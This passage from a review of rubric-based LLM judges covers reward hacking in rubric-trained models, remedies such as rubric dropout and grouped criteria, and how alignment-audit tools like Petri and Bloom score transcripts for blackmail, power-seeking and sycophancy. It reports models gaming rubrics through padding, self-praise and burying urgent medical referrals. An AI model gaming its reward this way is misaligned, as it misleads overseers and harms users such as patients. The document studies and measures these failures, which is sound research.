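About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 percent was on avoiding errors or other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer has more chances to include something the rubric rewards, and more chances to be wrong. The researchers describe this as a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model with differently balanced rubrics.

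### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair standard

The panel's "rubric-free" prompt was a short general rubric. It named the first five qualities in the table and described what high and low scores meant. It also instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The prompt therefore partly built in a preference for the original model, though most patients would probably share it.

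An overall preference is not necessarily better than a verdict based on specific criteria. On RubricBench, judges without a rubric often chose the answer that merely looked better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts only on applying criteria, not on choosing the better of two answers.

The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and avoiding faults made up 22.5 percent of the weight. Excluding ties, the panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82 percent on the main medical tasks.

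The strongest independent evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which used separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on rubric scores raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on these criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

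DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the verdicts on both sets of criteria, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap. The paper also had two judges compare answers from the original and trained models with no rubric at all. They preferred the original this often:

| Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
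| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges gave almost opposite results, so whether training seems to have helped could depend entirely on the choice of rubric-free judge. In writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. The evidence that training made answers worse is therefore good in medicine and much weaker elsewhere. A blind comparison of the two models' medical answers by physicians would provide a better standard than any of these judges, but neither study included one.

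### Planting a known bias

Ordinary training runs rarely show when reward hacking begins, because judges have several biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test bed by planting a known bias:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

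They trained Qwen3-4B in eight set-ups, with four features and two sets of tasks. In six of them, the model learned to exploit the bias. The table shows the training step at which the feature had become common in high-scoring answers and the total reward had clearly separated from the ordinary score:

| Planted feature | Instruction-following tasks | HealthBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
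| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The model generally exploited a feature sooner if that feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Training that made good answers more common would also have made the feature more common. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers at first, and the model took longest to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but changing the size of the bonus didn't change the pattern.

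The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bias towards particular words raised it only to 44.4, and with a bias towards blessings only to 43.2. Without the unbiased run for comparison, the damage in these two cases could be mistaken for modest progress. Training with a bias towards self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

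Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searched the training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the separate bonus. Its best version found all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined the logs one step at a time, each missed three of the six. The study didn't test any way of preventing the hacking.

### Leaving out criteria at random

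In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy, which was to ignore a random 30 or 50 percent of a task's criteria when calculating the reward at each training step. Within a step, all answers to the same task were scored on the same criteria, so they remained comparable. Because the criteria change between steps, a generic template that makes an answer look well organised earns points only some of the time.

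GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked the answers to separate test questions. These are Sonnet's scores with no dropout and with 50 percent dropout:

| Model size and test | Best score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Average late in training, no dropout | Average late in training, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
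| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the right time would have helped more, since the best score without dropout is higher than the late average with dropout in every row, but this requires a reliable signal, such as occasional checks by a stronger judge. Early stopping may also come too late for some qualities. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the separate physician criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

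Even with dropout, the training judge was far too lenient. After 600 steps on medical tasks, it passed the 8B model's answers on 87.1 percent of the criteria, while Sonnet passed them on 52.3 percent. Without dropout, the figures were 87.7 and 48.7 percent.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so dropping one may leave another that rewards the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late averages. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than changing nothing, with a late average of 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard compared with 28.2. Almost all of these results come from a single training run per set-up, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

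### Penalties and grouped criteria

There is little evidence that adding penalties helps when a rubric rewards content and overlooks faults. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with and without the criteria about common mistakes, and both scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes writing the penalties during training instead. A model looks for flaws that high-scoring answers share, such as padding or formulaic openings, and turns them into negative criteria. The method was designed for reward models trained on human preferences, so it may work differently with rubrics.

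*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Adding a needless, high-risk test did not lower the reward.

Their alternative groups the criteria into two to five parts, and a part earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria. Grouping the first two Moon criteria would give the shadow answer 0 out of 7 for them instead of 4. Each part also gets a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs:

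| Training reward | Separate physician criteria | Ordinary HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

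Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, within the variation between runs. Every trained model remained at least 17 points below the untrained one on the separate criteria, partly because points from different groups still add up, so longer answers can earn more. The untrained model's cautious answers scored well on those criteria but missed most of the specific requirements in the ordinary rubrics.

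A single overall score did as well as the groups with failure clauses, but the groups are easier to check because the judge gives a verdict on each one.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can also become less useful as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that early in training, nearly every answer may fail a demanding rubric, so the rewards hardly differ. Later, nearly every answer may pass, and the remaining differences may come from shortcuts.

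In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added criteria during training. For each task, a language model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It then wrote about eight new criteria to cover important differences that the rubric missed. The new criteria can catch faults that nobody predicted, such as an answer that persuades the judge by calling its own advice "the most relevant", and can reward good features that the original rubric left out. The method improved results by up to 8 percent over the human-written rubrics alone. Rezaei and colleagues kept the test rubrics fixed, so the gains don't come from an easier test.

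Fan and Yoon revise the wording of criteria between stages of training but try to keep the requirements the same. For instance, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". They accept a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on separate cases. The judge also scores whether an answer meets the criterion, contains the required content, and has evidence for it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Accuracy was 6.00 to 20.40 points higher than after training with a fixed judge on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and 2.46 to 3.19 points higher on HealthBench-Hard. The revised wording may account for only part of the gain, because the method also changes the criteria's weights, adds altered versions of the tasks, and rewards answers from which another model can recover key facts.

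When a rubric is updated in response to the model's answers, some faults earn rewards before anyone corrects them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training. *RAR^2* (2026) leaves the wording unchanged and keeps only criteria on which the judge's verdicts are stable and the answers differ. It improved two Qwen3 models' results by an average of 3.09 and 3.66 percent over the *Rubrics as Rewards* method. The stability requirement may matter, because simply giving more weight to criteria that separate the answers backfired in the dropout study. However, the requirement would not catch a judge that always accepts a mention of the topic in place of the required claim.

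## Reports from judges in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the judge, the rubric or the reward and kept the rest the same. Judges in everyday use are rarely tested this way. Outsiders know them mainly from benchmark papers, software documentation and company announcements, which tend to explain how a judge works but not how often it is wrong.

### How often researchers check their judges

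Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8 percent of text-generation studies with a model judge checked it against people. The survey they cite actually found 37.4 percent. The 8 percent is a share of all text-generation papers, most of which had no judge to check. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, give these counts:

| Papers | Number | Share that compared the judge with people |
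|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Those with a model judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Those with both a judge and human graders | 433 | 58.7% |

The researchers started with 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open models read each paper and answered four questions, including whether it used a model judge and whether it used human graders. The researchers used the majority answer, and a fourth model checked the results against the paper. They then kept the 30 most common tasks with open-ended text, such as dialogue and summarisation.

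The survey therefore relies on language models too, and the researchers checked them against human readers. The models agreed with the readers 95 percent of the time on whether a paper used a judge, across 110 papers. They agreed 89 percent of the time on whether a paper compared the judge with people, across 90 papers, so the 37.4 percent is approximate.

Language model judges appeared in less than 1 percent of papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025. That year, 16 percent of all papers compared a judge with people, which is only about a third of the papers that used a judge. Many of the others could probably have made the comparison with data they already had. Of the 179 papers that used both a model judge and human graders but didn't compare them, 76.3 percent had both assess at least one of the same criteria.

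The comparisons that do exist are less encouraging for rubrics than for overall scores. In 70 papers that people read in full, judges had moderately high median correlations with human graders on overall quality, but correlations near or below 0.4 on fluency and coherence. This may be partly because recent models nearly all write fluently, and correlations tend to be low when there is little variation. Still, a good correlation on overall quality doesn't show that a judge's verdicts on separate criteria are reliable.

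### Small and narrow checks

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) used 12,980 human-labelled records, far more than most studies, and reports a macro-F1 of 0.93 for sorting conversations by intent and type of retail product. It did not test the judge's quality scores, which matter more, against human labels. Only one person labelled each record, so the level of agreement between people is unknown.

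*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, compared its judge with human raters on 73 responses. They agreed on 70 (kappa 0.78). But the raters considered only 9 responses sycophantic, and the judge missed 3 of those. With so few cases, the true share it misses could be about 12 to 65 percent. The raters also agreed poorly on how sycophantic a response was, which is what the paper sets out to measure. The raters weren't independent of the author, who has withdrawn a higher agreement figure from the first version.

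*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) checked its judge panel against two people, who labelled 100 of its observations. On the distinction behind the paper's main result, the panel's kappa with them was 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.68 between the two people. The panel then regraded all 3,600 trials without seeing the tested models' reasoning. It gave the same label 94 percent of the time, and the main effect changed only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't depend on the judges having read that reasoning, though they could still share other biases.

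### A benchmark with five judges

Some benchmarks publish much more about their judges. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, of which 528 have their own rubric, usually with about six criteria. Writing and reviewing each problem took about 11 hours of human work. The rubric writers followed rules such as these:

| Rule | Criterion that breaks it | Criterion that follows it |
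|---|---|---|
| Include the answer | "Calculates the length of side AB" | "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" |
| Don't count a fact twice | "Larry killed Bob", next to "Bob is the victim" | "Larry was the killer" |
| Be specific | The response is easy to read | "Uses a bullet-point list" |

The first two rules make grading easier with little downside. The third can make grading less flexible, since a clear answer in short paragraphs would fail the bullet-point criterion.

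A judge receives a reference answer, the work and one criterion per call. It must return three labelled fields: an explanation, a score from 0 to 1 and its confidence, also from 0 to 1. The answer's total is:

total = sum of (score × confidence) ÷ number of criteria

Patel and colleagues call this a confidence-weighted average, but their formula does not divide by the sum of the confidences, as an ordinary weighted average would, so doubt can only lower the total. If the judge finds every criterion fully met with a confidence of 0.8, the answer gets 0.8, the same as if the judge were certain that it met only four criteria out of five. A failed criterion gets 0 however unsure the judge is. Good answers may therefore lose points because they are hard to check.

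One judge needs more than 4,000 calls to grade one set of answers to the whole benchmark. With five judges and five answers to each problem, that comes to about 100,000 calls for each model setting.

The five judges' average scores differ by up to 8.2 percentage points. The researchers estimate how lenient each judge is and subtract the difference from its scores. After this correction, any one of the five ranks a model within three places of its position on the combined leaderboard of 53 model configurations. Another lab can therefore add a model using only one of these five judges.

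The corrections add up to zero by design, so they measure leniency only relative to the panel's average. If all five judges pass too much work, the corrections leave that error in place. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all their scores come from language models, not human graders.

The judges agreed well with each other on individual criteria, with an average kappa of 0.82. Agreement was highest on quantitative reasoning (0.87) and lowest on constraints such as format and length (0.68). A program could check some of those constraints instead of a judge. For example, one problem asks for five explanations of exactly 100 words each.

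Agreement between judges also can't reveal a faulty rubric. In another problem, a chemist wants a paragraph describing a research problem to a friend who turned down a PhD in the same field. The rubric's only two criteria are that the paragraph doesn't explain the basics and doesn't make needless comparisons with the friend's job as a coal miner. "The experiment isn't working" would meet both without describing the problem, so all five judges could give it full marks.

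A human audit of a benchmark's grading is feasible. For *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding details in crowded images, three people checked 1,800 automatic verdicts and found a kappa of 0.93. VisualNeedle's grading is easier than GIM's because it only compares short answers with a reference, first by exact matching and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Scoring transcripts for bad behaviour

Alignment researchers use judges to look for behaviour such as deceiving a user. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model acts as an auditor, playing the user and simulating software tools for the model being tested. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it against a list of written criteria.

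According to the *Scorer* page of Petri's documentation, the judge returns a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension, a summary, its reasons and quotations from the transcript. The dimensions range from blackmail to being "fun or funny to interact with". The documentation's sample dimension for power-seeking lists several signs to look for but describes only scores of 1 and 10. The page advises users who write their own dimensions to compare a sample of scores with the transcripts, because the judge may interpret the wording differently than they intended.

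The quotations suit Petri's original purpose of picking out transcripts for people to read. In that use, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading. Scores must be more accurate when they are averaged to rank models, because nobody rereads every transcript behind the averages. Anthropic calls such metrics "inherently reductive" and recommends reading transcripts as well.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded all 362 transcripts per model. Using judges from three companies reduces the influence of any one judge's bias, but Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the two models with the best results. The announcement includes no comparison of the scores with human labels. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on which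 scenarios the researchers chose.

A score can also fall without the model behaving any better. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower on taking drastic action without being asked. Its researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material.

Judges agree less when scoring automated audits than on GIM's criteria, though the statistics aren't directly comparable. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three judges and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2's and Kimi K3's rankings of the transcripts had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with each other, but only 0.60 to 0.73 with MiniMax M2.5's. Without human labels, we can't tell whether MiniMax's scores were the least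 accurate or reflected something the other two judges missed.

### Bloom's comparison with human labels

Petri tests for many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models invent scenarios, act them out with the tested model and judge the transcripts. The judge rates how strongly the behaviour is present on a scale from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

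Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared eleven judge models' scores with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95 percent interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions after studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped these two more than the other nine.

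The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the judge could be poor at recognising one of them without much effect on the correlation. A rank correlation also can't show whether the cut-off at 7 is in the right place. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high, and Opus and the human labels agreed best at the low and high ends. The few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

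Another test of Bloom used models instructed to show ten quirks, such as promoting themselves, with those instructions hidden from the judge. Bloom scored the instructed models clearly higher than ordinary ones on nine quirks. It found no difference on self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that the whole system can detect obvious behaviour, but developers usually want to find rarer and subtler behaviour, which is harder.

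Some judges scored much more consistently than others. When researchers had each judge score 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot.

### A commercial judge that writes its own rubric

Amazon's cloud division sells a judge built on its Nova 2.0 Lite model. As AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* explains, the user supplies a task and two answers but no rubric or reference. The judge writes criteria for the task, gives each a weight, and scores both answers as yes or no or from 1 to 5. A score from 1 to 5 becomes a number from 0 to 1:

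normalised score = (score − 1) ÷ 4

For each answer, the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. It then subtracts answer B's total from answer A's, so totals of 0.65 for A and 0.78 for B give a margin of −0.13. AWS tells users to treat margins smaller than 0.1 as close and those larger than 0.2 as clear, but gives no error rates to support these limits.

The judge separately states which answer it prefers, considering the pair in both orders. That preference, not the margin, decides the winner, so B can win even if A has the higher total. AWS does this to preserve the judge's overall impression, but the rubric may then not explain the result. On RubricBench, judges that picked the winner themselves sometimes ignored failures they had just recorded.

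The sample criterion in the documentation is whether some code checks that a price is positive. The judge scores this from 1 to 5, although it sounds like a yes-or-no question. An expert reviewing the rubric might change that, but the judge writes and applies its criteria in the same run, with no review in between.

Because the criteria change with every task, an average total of 0.65 can't be compared with an average from another set of tasks. The margin is more informative, since the judge scores both answers in a pair on the same criteria. The summary of results gives wins, ties, totals and margins but no scores by criterion, so developers have to read the separate judgments to find out what their model does badly. AWS reports no comparison with human graders. In the RubricBench experiments, rubrics that judges wrote for themselves were much less useful than human ones, but the experiments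 didn't include Amazon's judge.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published advice for companies that use judges. A news report by Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three steps:

1. Grade the same work several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.
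3. Use separate judges for separate criteria, and at least two different models on the same work.

Large swings in the first step can also come from the judge model rather than the rubric. In the second step, a company should also count false passes and false rejections separately, because a statistic like kappa doesn't distinguish between them.

Google's advice draws on published research into judges' biases. Lagonsin's report includes no figures from Google's own use of judges, so it doesn't show whether companies that follow the advice get better scores.

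### Missing error rates and version histories

The four judging systems described here differ in how much evidence their developers provide:

| System | Judge | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | Five named models | None |
| Petri 2.0 | Three named models | None in the announcement |
| Bloom | Claude Opus 4.1 in the main tests | 40 transcripts, with 12 behaviours pooled |
| AWS | A model built on Nova 2.0 Lite | None in the documentation |

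None of these reports gives error rates for individual criteria, which matter most for rare behaviour. If one transcript in 100 contains blackmail, and the judge flags every such transcript but also 2 percent of harmless ones, about two in three of its flags will be false alarms. An overall correlation across 12 behaviours wouldn't reveal this. Even the audit of Google's AI Overviews, which re-tested its judge on thousands of physician verdicts, re-tested it on only 34 shared criteria.

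Changing the judge makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, the judges for Claude Mythos Preview were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all different versions from those used in Petri 2.0. If a new model scores better than an older one did at its release, the change of judges could be part of the reason. Regrading the old transcripts with the new judges would show whether it was.

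The rubrics change too. Petri's original documentation lists 36 dimensions. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops the tool, mentions 38 in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*. Gupta and colleagues ask anyone who reports a Bloom result to include the configuration file, which records the behaviour description and the models chosen. GIM's developers plan to version each release of the problems and judge corrections. Records like these at least let others repeat the grading and find out whether a changed score came from the model, the judge or the rubric.
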